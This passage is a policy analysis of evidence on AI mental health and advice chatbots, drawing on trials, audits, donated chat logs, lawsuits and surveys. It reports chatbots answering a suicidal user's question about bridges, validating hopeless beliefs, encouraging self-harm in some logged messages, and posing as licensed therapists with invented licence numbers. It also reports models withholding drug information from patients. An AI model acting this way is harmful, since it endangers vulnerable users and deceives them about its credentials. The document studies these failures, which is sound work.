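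Those percentages compare users with their own starting point. People with depression on the waiting list also improved, by about 4 points on a 27-point scale, while Therabot users improved by about 8. The chatbot therefore accounts for roughly half of its users' improvement, which is still a large effect. But the staff who monitored the conversations stepped in 28 times, 15 over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts and 13 to correct Therabot's messages. Heinz concluded that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health care. Dartmouth had been developing Therabot since 2019, so the result also comes from an early generation of language models.

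*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, 2026) tested two chatbots without human monitors. For three weeks in the winter of 2024–25, 44 adults used ChatMind, a purpose-built therapy app, and 60 used ordinary ChatGPT, mostly with the GPT-4o model. Another 43 only filled in questionnaires. Compared with the questionnaire group, depression scores fell by 2.7 points more with ChatMind (0.47 standard deviations) and 2.5 points more with ChatGPT (0.44 standard deviations). Both differences are below the 3.3 points that researchers commonly treat as the smallest improvement that matters to a patient. Neither chatbot clearly improved anxiety, well-being or daily functioning.

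The average across trials is lower. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarizes a review of 20 randomized trials in which generative AI reduced depression by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. That would leave the average user better off than about 58 percent of the comparison group. The effect is smaller than the 0.32 that Karyotaki and colleagues found for lay counsellors. By a stricter calculation, both this effect and the smaller one on anxiety could be due to chance. The reviewers judged only two of the 20 trials to be at low risk of bias.

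Another review, *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (2026), covers chatbots that teach people to question unhelpful thoughts and change their habits, an approach known as CBT. It finds that the chatbots reduced depression by 0.40 standard deviations across ten trials and had practically no effect on anxiety across eight.

AI advice may improve well-being in people who are not ill. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) reports a six-week trial of Flourish, a well-being app, among 486 American undergraduates in autumn 2024. Students given the app improved in well-being relative to those on a waiting list, but not in depression, anxiety or stress. Most students had few symptoms to begin with, so there was little to reduce.

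### The same exercises without a chatbot

In 2024 the company Limbic compared its app, Limbic Care, with a PDF workbook that contained the same CBT exercises. The trial enrolled 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. Over six weeks, app users spent an average of 61 minutes on the app, and workbook users spent 16 minutes on the workbook. Depression scores nevertheless fell by similar amounts, 3.0 points with the app and 2.8 with the workbook. Anxiety scores fell by 2.7 points with the app and 3.5 with the workbook, and the rate of improvement did not clearly differ between the groups.

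Sixteen minutes with a PDF seems too little to explain an improvement of about 3 points. Much of the improvement in both groups may have come from the passage of time, but the trial had no untreated group to measure this. Anxiety fell faster among people who did more of the app's guided sessions, but they chose to do more and may have been more motivated from the start.

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, find a similar pattern among university students. Chatbots helped more than passive alternatives such as waiting lists, but not reliably more than other conversational programs. The Illinois law leaves self-help materials on sale, so some of Ash's users could switch to a book with little harm to their health, but only if they read it. By the sixth week, the average person with a workbook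 was looking at it for half a minute a week.

### Apps compared with human therapists

In a four-week trial run before generative AI was common, the chatbot Woebot reduced depression about as much as a CBT group led by a clinician, according to the review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*.

Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues ran a much larger trial in Israel in 2025, reported in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms* (2026). They compared 12 weeks with an app called Kai, 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy, and a waiting list, among 995 distressed students. *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (2026) gives more detail on 977 students in what appears to be the same trial. Anxiety scores ended about 2 points lower with Kai than in either other group. Depression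 scores were 1.9 points lower with Kai than on the waiting list, but not clearly lower than in group therapy.

This is weaker evidence against therapists than it sounds. Group therapy did no better than the waiting list on anxiety, so Kai outperformed a treatment that had not worked. Kai's users improved by only 0.9 points on anxiety. The rest of the gap came from the other students getting worse, perhaps partly because Israel was at war.

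Of the students on the waiting list who began above the clinical cutoff for anxiety, only 7 percent were below it 12 weeks later, against 57 percent of Kai's users. The 7 percent figure is also oddly low, because people with unusually high scores tend to score lower the next time even without treatment, and more than half of the waiting students who began above the cutoff for post-traumatic stress did fall below it. ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD* identifies Shoshani as chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, so an independent repeat of the trial would be valuable.

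In the trial, Kai reduced anxiety by 2.9 points among very lonely students and by 1.1 points among the least lonely, relative to the waiting list. The very lonely students also spent about twice as long using it. If this holds elsewhere, people with few others to talk to would lose the most from a ban. But Shoshani and colleagues note that relying on AI could discourage such people from forming human relationships, and the three-month follow-up was too short to rule that out.

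Stockholm University's *AI or human?* (2026) describes a trial that separated the quality of AI feedback from people's opinion of AI. Between August 2025 and April 2026, the researchers recruited 263 adults with social anxiety and randomly assigned them to six groups. Four of the groups took a nine-week online CBT course with weekly written feedback from either an AI model or a therapist, and the researchers misled half of these participants about who wrote it. About three in four had expected better results from a human. On a standard scale, social anxiety fell from around 40 points to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with a therapist's. Participants' beliefs about who wrote the feedback made no measurable difference, and the groups reported similar adverse effects.

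A licensed psychologist checked every AI message before it went out, although none needed changing. The course, based on a self-help book, may also have produced most of the benefit in every group. The researchers plan a larger study to test whether the two kinds of feedback are fully equivalent. For now, the result supports an arrangement in which a professional approves what the AI writes and can therefore see more patients, which Vermont seems to allow and Illinois restricts. This would help people on a therapist's waiting list, but it would help people without a therapist only if the time saved lowered prices or opened up places.

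### Purpose-built apps and ordinary chatbots

Kuta's comparison of ChatMind with ChatGPT is the most relevant to people who lose an app and move to a general-purpose chatbot. On the trial's estimates, their depression would improve by 0.2 points less than if they had kept the app, compared with 2.7 points less if they stopped using AI altogether. The 0.2-point figure is very uncertain, and the true difference could plausibly be almost half a standard deviation in ChatMind's favour or nearly as much in ChatGPT's. The trial also recruited from another app owned by ChatMind's parent company and excluded people under psychiatric treatment.

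How much people use a product can matter as much as its design, and the trials differ on whether people use purpose-built tools more than general chatbots. In Kuta's trial, 62 percent of the ChatGPT group completed every session but only 39 percent of the ChatMind group did, possibly because ChatMind required a promotional code and followed a fixed format. *GenAI-DBT* (2026) reports the reverse in a pilot with 45 students, who stuck to a purpose-built mindfulness tool in 71 percent of weeks, a general chatbot in 42 percent, and a plain web page in 53 percent. With about 15 students in each group, a few busy people could have produced that difference.

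The strongest claim for specialized software comes from Limbic, a company that sells it. *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Limbic's paper, describes a study in which 227 people had a live session with a human CBT therapist, a general model such as GPT-4 or Claude, or the same model plus Limbic's clinical software. Twenty-two clinicians then rated the transcripts without knowing which was which. According to City AM's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, a reprint of the company's press release, the added software raised a model's average score by 43 percent, and 74 percent of the AI sessions scored higher than the top tenth of human ones.

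Clinicians rated how closely a session followed good CBT practice, and a session can do that well without making the client better. According to the press release, 52 percent of real users with the most exposure to the software recovered, compared with 33 percent of those with less. Exposure was not assigned at random, so people who were already improving may have kept using the software longer. The same pattern appeared in the trial of Limbic Care, where the most engaged users improved more even though the app as a whole did no better than a PDF.

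If purpose-built apps turn out to be no better than ChatGPT, users who switch to it after a ban would lose little, but the ban would also do little to protect them. Justifying different legal treatment for the two would require evidence that they differ in benefit or harm, and no trial has yet measured either difference precisely.

### Dropout and rare harm

Trials lose participants, and those who leave may be the ones who got no benefit or felt worse.

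| Trial | Completed the last survey | Who could not take part | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatMind and ChatGPT | 48% or 63% | People in psychiatric treatment | No adverse events reported |
| Limbic Care | 83% | People in therapy or at risk of self-harm | 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported an adverse event; no serious ones linked to either |
| Kai | 64%, three months after treatment | People in therapy or with a severe disorder | Clinicians reviewed messages that suggested acute distress |

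Kuta gives two dropout figures for the ChatMind group because the paper's table puts dropout at two-thirds and its text puts it at about one-third. If the table is right, the estimate for ChatMind depends heavily on assumptions about people who never reported back.

Together, the trials of Therabot, ChatMind, ChatGPT, Limbic Care and Kai gave about 860 people access to AI, too few to reliably detect a harm that affects one user in 1,000. The trials also mostly excluded the people at greatest risk and often had humans ready to intervene. They are reasonable evidence that the average user isn't harmed, but poor evidence about someone who uses the same software alone in a crisis. Audits and lawsuits cover more of those cases.

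### Patients who ask a chatbot before seeing a doctor

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that gave a chatbot available in 2025 to patients who already had a doctor. The experiment covered more than 10,000 outpatient visits over a month at a public hospital in China. The researchers randomly offered some patients access to the chatbot before their appointment, and 17 percent of those patients used it. Younger, male and employed patients were more likely to do so.

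The chatbot attached a warning to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95 percent of the time. Offering patients the chatbot reduced the share who received a prescription from their doctor by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 percent, and raised the share who had a test by 2.7 points, from 23 percent. These averages include the many patients who ignored the offer. Among those who used the chatbot because of it, the estimated changes were a fall of 27 points in prescriptions and a rise of 16 points in tests.

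Total spending did not change, and patients were no more likely to return within two weeks. It is unclear whether patients were better off. Chinese hospitals are known to overprescribe some drugs, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Patients offered the chatbot were less satisfied and said they were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, although they bought their medicines and completed their tests as often as others. Doctors found them less compliant but better at describing their symptoms.

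Chen and colleagues attribute the chatbot's caution to developers' fear of lawsuits, since a company risks more by recommending the wrong drug than by recommending a needless test. The experiment did not vary the legal risk, so it cannot confirm this. If they are right, a rule that punished only bad advice about drugs would push patients further towards tests. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' input. A patient with no doctor would have had nobody to correct the chatbot's advice or act on it, so the experiment is weak evidence about AI as a replacement for medical care.

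### When the software improves and the law does not

Most of these results come from software that companies have since replaced. Kuta's participants talked to GPT-4o in the winter of 2024–25, and the results appeared in 2026. A small benefit in that trial does not show that today's models would help as little.

However, newer models do not always give better advice. In *When AI Gives Advice*, Kumar, Chahal and colleagues (2026) took 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit. People used to giving advice, such as teachers, fitness coaches and counsellors, rated replies without knowing who had written them. They ranked both GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5 above the reply that Reddit users had voted best. But they rated GPT-4o better than GPT-5 on every measure except eagerness to please, which seemed lower in GPT-5. The study excluded crises and did not test whether the advice worked.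 Still, it suggests that a pass on a safety or quality test should not automatically carry over to a model's successor.

How improvement in AI affects a legal standard depends on what the standard measures. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an app and a general-purpose chatbot each reduce depression by one more point every year, compared with no treatment. One state requires apps to achieve a reduction of at least 3 points, while another requires a human therapist however good the app is.

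| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit of the app | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Benefit of the general-purpose chatbot | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| App allowed under the 3-point standard? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss under the human requirement, if the user goes without | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Loss under the human requirement, if the user moves to the chatbot | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The 3-point standard keeps the app off the market in year 1 and admits it by year 3. By year 5, an app half as good as the leading one would pass, so approval would mislead users who took it as a sign of high quality. Companies would still have to pay for the test. To keep the standard useful, the state would have to raise it regularly or define it relative to other available services. Utah's voluntary standard compares a chatbot's risks with those of a licensed therapist, so at least its meaning does not depend on how good chatbots were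 when the law passed.

A standard can also slow improvement if every new version needs its own trial. If the trial takes 18 months, users in the example get an app 1.5 points worse than the one the company could sell without the trial. Exempting updates from testing would avoid that delay but also allow updates that make the advice worse, as GPT-5 seems to have done on Kumar's measures.

Under the human requirement, the loss triples over the same period for people who cannot afford a therapist and do not use a general-purpose chatbot either, perhaps because they distrust it or never think of asking it. People who switch to the chatbot lose no more than before, because the chatbot improves too. Of the five state bans, those in Illinois and Nevada come closest to this kind of rule.

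As apps improve, repealing the rule would help people without care more, but therapists would also lose more clients to the apps. If the apps got worse, or proved dangerous in ways that trials had missed, the rule would protect users without needing to be amended.

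## Audits, user data and lawsuits: who is harmed by AI advice

The trials of therapy chatbots gave AI to about 860 people, while more than 900 million people a week were using ChatGPT by February 2026, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). A harm that affected one user in 100,000 would almost certainly not show up in those trials, but it would reach 9,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users. The trials also mostly left out the people at greatest risk. To look for such harms, researchers audit chatbots by sending them test messages and grading the replies, or they study real conversations. Lawsuits add detailed accounts of individual cases.

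### Replies to suicidal users

In 2025 Jared Moore and colleagues sent language models and commercial therapy bots messages that a therapist might hear. In one, a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges nearby, and some bots simply answered the question. The models also expressed more stigma towards people with schizophrenia or alcohol dependence than towards people with depression. Human therapists responded appropriately to the same messages much more often. Most later audits don't include a comparison with human therapists.

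Newer models respond better at the start of a conversation but can still fail later. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) used software to play a suicidal teenage girl. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognized the danger in their first replies. Eleven turns into the conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro described her wish to escape as a desire for peace and suggested distractions, without offering a crisis line. Grok 4.3 gave crisis numbers but endorsed her hopeless beliefs in the same reply. These examples come from a single run, so they don't show how often chatbots fail in these ways.

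*What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (Nepal, Heo and colleagues, 2026) measured one such failure in 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots in September 2026. A simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, turned down every suggestion of outside help up to ten times, and then changed the subject. All 17 chatbots recommended outside help, and in 99.7 percent of conversations they did so in the first reply. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always stopped recommending it after one refusal, while Gemini 3.7 Flash typically continued through all ten. In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one stopped sooner.

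The Claude models rarely repeated the referral but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash kept repeating the referral but almost never asked about safety once the subject had changed. It is unclear which is better for the user because, as Nepal and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested which approach leads people to get help. Their study used the models without the extra instructions and safety filters that companies may add to their consumer apps.

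Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. Every chatbot in the audit would probably pass a test based on the first reply. A more demanding standard could check whether the chatbot asks why the user is refusing help. Only 2 percent of the replies that urged outside help asked this. The question matters most for people with few alternatives. The woman in Chicago might refuse a referral because of the cost, and a chatbot that learned this could look for a free clinic.

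### Advice about treatment

In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) asked 41 models what they would recommend for 19 invented cases. Each case had three versions, written as if by a clinician, a relative or the patient. Much of the advice was conventional. Of the responses about generalized anxiety, 92 percent recommended cognitive behavioral therapy. Of the 541 that mentioned a benzodiazepine, a sedative that can cause dependence, 539 included a warning, a time limit or a statement that it was not a first choice. The models also recommended far fewer treatments for a case of ordinary stress than for an illness.

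Models gave patients less information than they gave clinicians. When asked the open question of what to do about binge-eating disorder, they named lisdexamfetamine, the only drug with FDA approval for it, in 92 percent of replies to clinicians and 18 percent of replies to patients. Part of the gap may arise because the patient's version of the question often left out the diagnosis, which the clinician's version always named. Caution is also reasonable because the drug carries significant risks for people with bulimia, anorexia or bipolar disorder, and a patient's description may not make clear which illness they have.

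Ninety-five percent of the models' replies to patients and relatives included advice to consult a professional. A patient with a doctor can follow that advice and hear about the drug at the appointment, but a patient without one gets less information and a referral that may be useless. Experts disagree about the right treatments, so Flathers and colleagues did not mark answers as right or wrong, and the audit cannot show how often either patient would come to harm.

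### Advice about the law

In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) built their test from 65 court cases about people who had given legal help without a licence. They turned each case into a conversation in which a user asked for the same help, and ran it repeatedly through 23 models. By their count, 58 percent of the 26,910 responses gave advice that courts reserve for lawyers, and newer models gave it more often. The rate was 36 percentage points higher for Claude Fable 5 than for the older Claude Haiku 4.5. Between the two releases, Anthropic dropped guidance telling its models to avoid specific legal advice.

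Excellent advice would also count towards the 58 percent, so the figure is not a rate of harm. To assess quality, Escher and colleagues asked four practising attorneys to read ten conversations each. The attorneys mainly complained that chatbots answered without finding out enough about the user. When asked how to stop the forced sale of a home, several models suggested steps such as filing for bankruptcy. One attorney objected that a lawyer would first examine the owner's finances and ask whether delay would help. A chatbot that offered to fill out an immigration form asked for the user's arrest and removal history, although the law does not protect such a conversation the way it protects one with a lawyer.

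Forty conversations are too few to establish an error rate, and the attorneys did not compare them with advice from human lawyers or with how people manage on their own. The audit does suggest that immigrants have the most to lose, because those who follow bad advice may be deported, and a later court ruling may not be able to reverse that. Escher and colleagues cite research on human advisers showing that lawyers complain about unlicensed practice more often than consumers do, and that most enforcement officials see few serious injuries in a year. That pattern would fit a rule that mainly protects lawyers' incomes, although injured clients may also not know where to complain.

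### Real conversations

Standard tests of health AI include few questions about emergencies. *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation* (2026) found that less than 0.7 percent of test questions concerned self-harm or suicidal thoughts. Only nine of the 73 questions on suicidal thoughts came from tests built as conversations. Records of actual use avoid this problem and also include what users said earlier.

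For *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories. They found 15,555 health conversations and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro score the safety of ChatGPT's replies from 1 to 7. They counted a conversation as high-risk if its worst reply scored 3 or less. Between 21 and 26 percent of conversations were high-risk, depending on the country, and more than half of the users had at least one. One researcher read a sample of 128 high-risk conversations. In 61 of them ChatGPT gave wrong or harmful advice, and in 56 it failed to refer the user to a professional or played down the urgency.

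They then rescored 5,657 of the conversations after giving Gemini what the same user had revealed in earlier chats. The high-risk share rose by 13 to 17 percentage points, and about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe were now rated high-risk. Ratings of fitness advice changed most. Fasting, for example, is fairly safe for a healthy adult but dangerous for someone who told ChatGPT last month about a stomach ulcer. A legal standard based on tests with invented users who have no history would miss this danger, which falls on people who are already ill.

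All these figures are an AI model's judgments of risk, and a score of 3 means only "somewhat unsafe". Nobody checked whether users followed the advice or became ill. The model may also be more likely to rate advice as unsafe when it has just read about a user's illnesses. The study did not include answers to the same questions from local doctors, pharmacists or relatives, whose advice might be better or worse.

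The high-risk share rose with each main ChatGPT model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although it fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that an update to GPT-5 cut unsatisfactory replies about suicide and self-harm by 65 percent. Both findings could be right, because OpenAI measured replies about a crisis it had specifically trained the model to handle, while most of the donated conversations were about everyday health. OpenAI also used its own definition of a satisfactory reply.

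OpenAI estimated in the same document that 0.15 percent of users in a given week showed explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07 percent showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* calculates that, with 800 million users, those shares are 1.2 million and 560,000 people. OpenAI's February 2026 update gave no new shares, and NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) still used the old ones in September.

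OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change these numbers greatly. If its system wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 non-suicidal users, about 800,000 of the 1.2 million would be false alarms. The system could also miss people who hint at suicide without naming it. More importantly, the figures count people in distress, not people ChatGPT harmed. Many of them were probably suicidal before they opened ChatGPT.

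There is much less evidence of harmful replies to real people in crisis. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) identified 69 messages in which users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56 percent of cases, and encouraged or assisted it in 10 percent. That 10 percent is about seven messages, from people whose conversations had already gone badly wrong, so the rate for ordinary users could be far lower.

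*Beyond Simulations* (2026) describes an audit that checked 20,000 real conversations on the app Ash to see whether its safeguards delivered crisis resources to users at risk. If a failure happens once in 100,000 conversations, even a sample of this size has an 82 percent chance of containing no example of it.

### What the lawsuits allege

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI that August, alleging that ChatGPT guided him towards his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and said in a court filing that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. If so, the case illustrates why counting referrals is a poor measure of safety. By October 2026, dozens of private suits against the company had followed, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). A California court has combined some of the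 mental health cases into one proceeding, and OpenAI asks the public to reserve judgment until the facts emerge there.

States have also sued OpenAI, beginning with Florida in June 2026. Florida accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to children while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed separate suits under their consumer protection laws. Iowa alleges that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026). Arizona alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from confiding in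 their parents.

The states want penalties, damages and court orders that would change how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). OpenAI replied that it already has protections for teenagers, including parental controls and break reminders, and that rules should apply to the whole industry. Chakarian's *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (2026) covers a report that one of OpenAI's protections did not warn parents as intended.

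None of the eight states that sued bans AI therapy. Their suits concern a general-purpose chatbot, and nearly all the evidence of harm described here also concerns chatbots of that kind, which the bans in other states mostly don't cover. This evidence therefore does little to justify removing an app such as Ash, and it makes it more worrying that Ash's users might move to ChatGPT.

A complaint about false credentials fits existing laws better. In 2025 a coalition asked regulators in every state to investigate therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. According to the Consumer Federation of America's *Illinois Passes Commonsense Controls on Use of AI in Mental Health Care*, these characters posed as licensed therapists, made up licence numbers and falsely promised confidentiality.

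Bad advice can also harm third parties. Escher and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which the insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT advised a claimant and drafted dozens of her court filings, which the insurer then had to answer. OpenAI responds that ChatGPT is a tool, not a person, and so cannot practise law.

### From cases to a rate

A court can examine one death in far more detail than a survey can. It may eventually decide that ChatGPT caused a particular death, but that would not show how many others ChatGPT caused or prevented. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a study of people who turned to AI in a crisis, concludes that it remains unclear how often such incidents happen and what causes them.

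| Evidence | What it measures | What an estimate of harm would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Suicide audit by Nepal and colleagues | Replies to a scripted user | What real users do after each kind of reply |
| Treatment audit by Flathers and colleagues | Treatments that models name | Agreed answers, and doctors' answers to the same cases |
| Legal audit by Escher and colleagues | Advice reserved for lawyers | Results for similar people with a chatbot, a lawyer or no help |
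| Donated chats studied by Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Risk as an AI model judges it | Users' later health, and the advice they would otherwise have had |
| Figures from OpenAI | Signs of distress | What happened to those users, and to similar people without ChatGPT |
| Lawsuits | Alleged harm in single cases | Similar users who were unharmed or whom the chatbot helped |

The World Health Organization estimates that about 9 in every 100,000 people die by suicide each year. At that rate, about 81,000 of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users would die by suicide in a year even if it had no effect on anyone, and some of them would have discussed their plans with it. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 1 percent, it would cause or prevent about 800 deaths a year. The lawsuits might look much the same in either case, because nobody sues over a death that was prevented.

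The number of deaths that would justify taking a chatbot away depends on how much its users would lose. Suppose the chatbot is worth $100 a year to a person with no other help, and preventing a death is worth $10 million, somewhat less than the figure American agencies use when they assess safety rules. If deaths are the only serious harm, removing the chatbot does this group more good than harm only if it causes more than one death a year per 100,000 users, after subtracting any deaths it prevents. One extra death per 100,000 would raise a suicide rate of 9 per 100,000 by about a ninth. People who could easily see a therapist instead might lose only $10 a year, which lowers the threshold to one death a year per million users. A ban could therefore be justified for them even if the same chatbot should stay available to people with no other help. Existing evidence is not precise enough to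 show whether the true effect exceeds either threshold.

### Whether the people most at risk have alternatives

That comparison assumes that both groups face the same risk, which may be wrong. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella argue that unsafe advice does the most harm to people with the fewest alternatives, since a missing referral matters most where doctors are hard to reach. This is plausible, but they did not measure it. They recorded users' age and gender but not their access to doctors, and their volunteers were online workers, who are probably better connected than most people in their countries. They did find that older users' conversations were more likely to become high-risk once Gemini had access to their history, apparently because these users had disclosed more illness.

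Some of the worst cases involve people who did have alternatives. The woman in Chatterjee's story who confided only in ChatGPT had parents, a best friend and a therapist. Nepal and colleagues cite a wider pattern in which people with more severe symptoms tend to be the least willing to seek help. Without a chatbot, such people might finally tell someone or might tell no one, and the number of therapists nearby is of little use in predicting which.

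If serious harm is concentrated among people who have a professional but confide in a chatbot, a ban mainly protects them, while people with no professional lose the most. If it is concentrated among people with no other help, they would both gain and lose the most from a ban. A standard that made the chatbot safer would suit them better, because they would keep the service. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that in most high-risk cases the information needed to avoid the danger was already in the user's history, so a standard could require companies to use it, with some loss of privacy.

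OpenAI could help settle which group is larger. It already estimates how many users show signs of suicidal intent, and many of those users have probably mentioned whether they see a therapist, take medication or cannot afford care. An outside team could count those statements without publishing any conversation, and compare the replies given to people with and without professional help.

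## Surveys of users and a calculation by group

Until OpenAI allows such a count, surveys are the best evidence on who could turn to a professional instead of a chatbot. Several large surveys from 2025 and 2026 asked Americans whether they use AI for health advice, why they do, and whether they also see a doctor or therapist. The results describe what people do now, so any estimate of a ban's effects requires assumptions about what they would do if a service disappeared.

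### Who uses AI for health advice

KFF (2026), an American health policy research organization, surveyed 1,343 adults in February and March 2026. In the previous year, 29 percent had asked AI about their physical health and 16 percent about their mental health. Insured and uninsured adults were about equally likely to ask about physical health, but 30 percent of uninsured adults had asked about mental health, compared with 14 percent of insured adults.

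Mental health use was also higher among adults under 30 (28 percent) than among those aged 50 and over (8 percent), and higher among Black (21 percent) and Hispanic adults (19 percent) than among White adults (12 percent). Young and Hispanic adults are more likely to lack insurance, so some of the apparent effect of insurance may be an effect of age.

Richer people use AI for health at least as much as poorer people do. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 adults from June 2026. In it, 34 percent of adults used chatbots for health, including 48 percent of those with upper incomes and 28 percent of those with lower incomes. People with more money and education use chatbots more for everything. A KFF (2026) poll of 2,480 adults in May 2026 found less variation, with about three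 in ten people in each income group using AI for health at least monthly. Two years earlier, 17 percent of all adults had done so.

For *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI*, Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues surveyed 1,805 adults aged 18 to 49 in October 2025 about mental health alone. They too found no consistent pattern by income. The odds of using AI for mental health support were about twice as high for Black respondents as for White respondents, even after adjustment for income, education and symptoms.

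In that survey, 35 percent used AI for mental health in a typical week, a higher share than KFF found in any age group over a whole year. Ueda and colleagues recruited from a commercial online panel, whose members probably spend more time with such tools than most people do, so comparisons within the sample are more useful than the totals.

*AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,009 people aged 12 to 21 in November 2025 and found that 19.2 percent had asked a chatbot for mental health advice. The figure was 13.1 percent a year earlier, according to RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026).

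*Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support* (Dolan, 2026) reports a rate of only 2.7 percent in a survey of more than 24,000 secondary school students in England. Wording may explain part of the gap with the American survey, which asked about advice when feeling "sad, angry, nervous or stressed", while the English students reported on mental health support. A student who asks ChatGPT how to calm down before an exam might say yes to the American question and no to the English one.

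People in distress use AI more. Gawel (2026) reports in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* that almost half of generative AI users in severe psychological distress turn to it for help, compared with nearly a third of all adult users. Ueda and colleagues found that people who had thought about suicide in the past year were no more likely than others to use AI for mental health, but had 2.4 times the odds of using it heavily, for example every day.

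Nearly all these figures describe general-purpose chatbots, which the state bans mostly do not cover. When Ueda and colleagues asked people to name up to three usual sources of support, 343 chose general AI tools and only 111, or 6 percent of the sample, chose a mental health chatbot. Users of a purpose-built service such as Ash may differ from users of general chatbots in ways the surveys do not show.

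### Cost is a major reason for a minority

The survey company Gallup and the nonprofit West Health questioned 5,660 adults between October and December 2025. According to West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI Before, After, and Sometimes Instead of* (2026), a quarter had used AI for health advice. The table compares the reasons recent users gave with those in KFF's March poll.

| Reason for using AI | KFF: a "major reason" in the past year | West Health-Gallup: a reason in the past 30 days |
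|---|---|---|
| Wanted a quick answer | 65% | 71% |
| Could not afford a professional | 19% | 14% |
| Did not want to pay for a visit | – | 27% |
| No regular provider, or could not get an appointment | 18% | – |
| Could not access a provider | – | 16% |
| Wanted help outside business hours | – | 42% |
| Wanted privacy, or felt embarrassed | 36% | 18% |

Another 27 percent of the users in KFF's poll called cost a minor reason, TechTarget reports, so it played some part for nearly half of them. Pew worded its question differently and got a higher figure. In its survey, 22 percent of all adults, or about two-thirds of those who used chatbots for health, used them to get information at little or no cost. Low cost apparently also appeals to many people who could afford a doctor.

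Users' reasons for turning to AI vary widely by income and age. Among users with household incomes below $40,000, 32 percent told KFF that being unable to afford a provider was a major reason. In the West Health-Gallup survey, 32 percent of adults earning less than $24,000 had turned to AI because they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2 percent of those earning $180,000 or more. In KFF's poll, 38 percent of users under 30 cited the lack of a provider or an appointment as a major reason, compared with 6 percent of those aged 50 and over.

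Some people who see a professional still prefer to confide in a chatbot. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026) surveyed 202 people, many with severe symptoms and most in contact with professional care. About 31 percent said they used AI because they could not afford professional support, but more said they did not want to burden other people. One in five feared what might happen if they told a professional. One participant, caring for a husband with Alzheimer's disease, worried that nobody would look after him if the hospital admitted her.

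People's stated reasons for using an app are a poor guide to what they would do after a ban. A person who says she uses it for its speed may also be unable to afford a therapist. Another who blames the cost of therapy might find the money once the app is gone. People can also give several reasons, and the polls do not show which one would determine their choice.

### Who also sees a professional

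In KFF's March poll, 58 percent of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, but only 42 percent of those who had asked about their mental health followed up with a mental health professional. The second figure comes from 234 people and has a margin of error of eight points. Some of those who didn't follow up will have had a minor worry that didn't require it.

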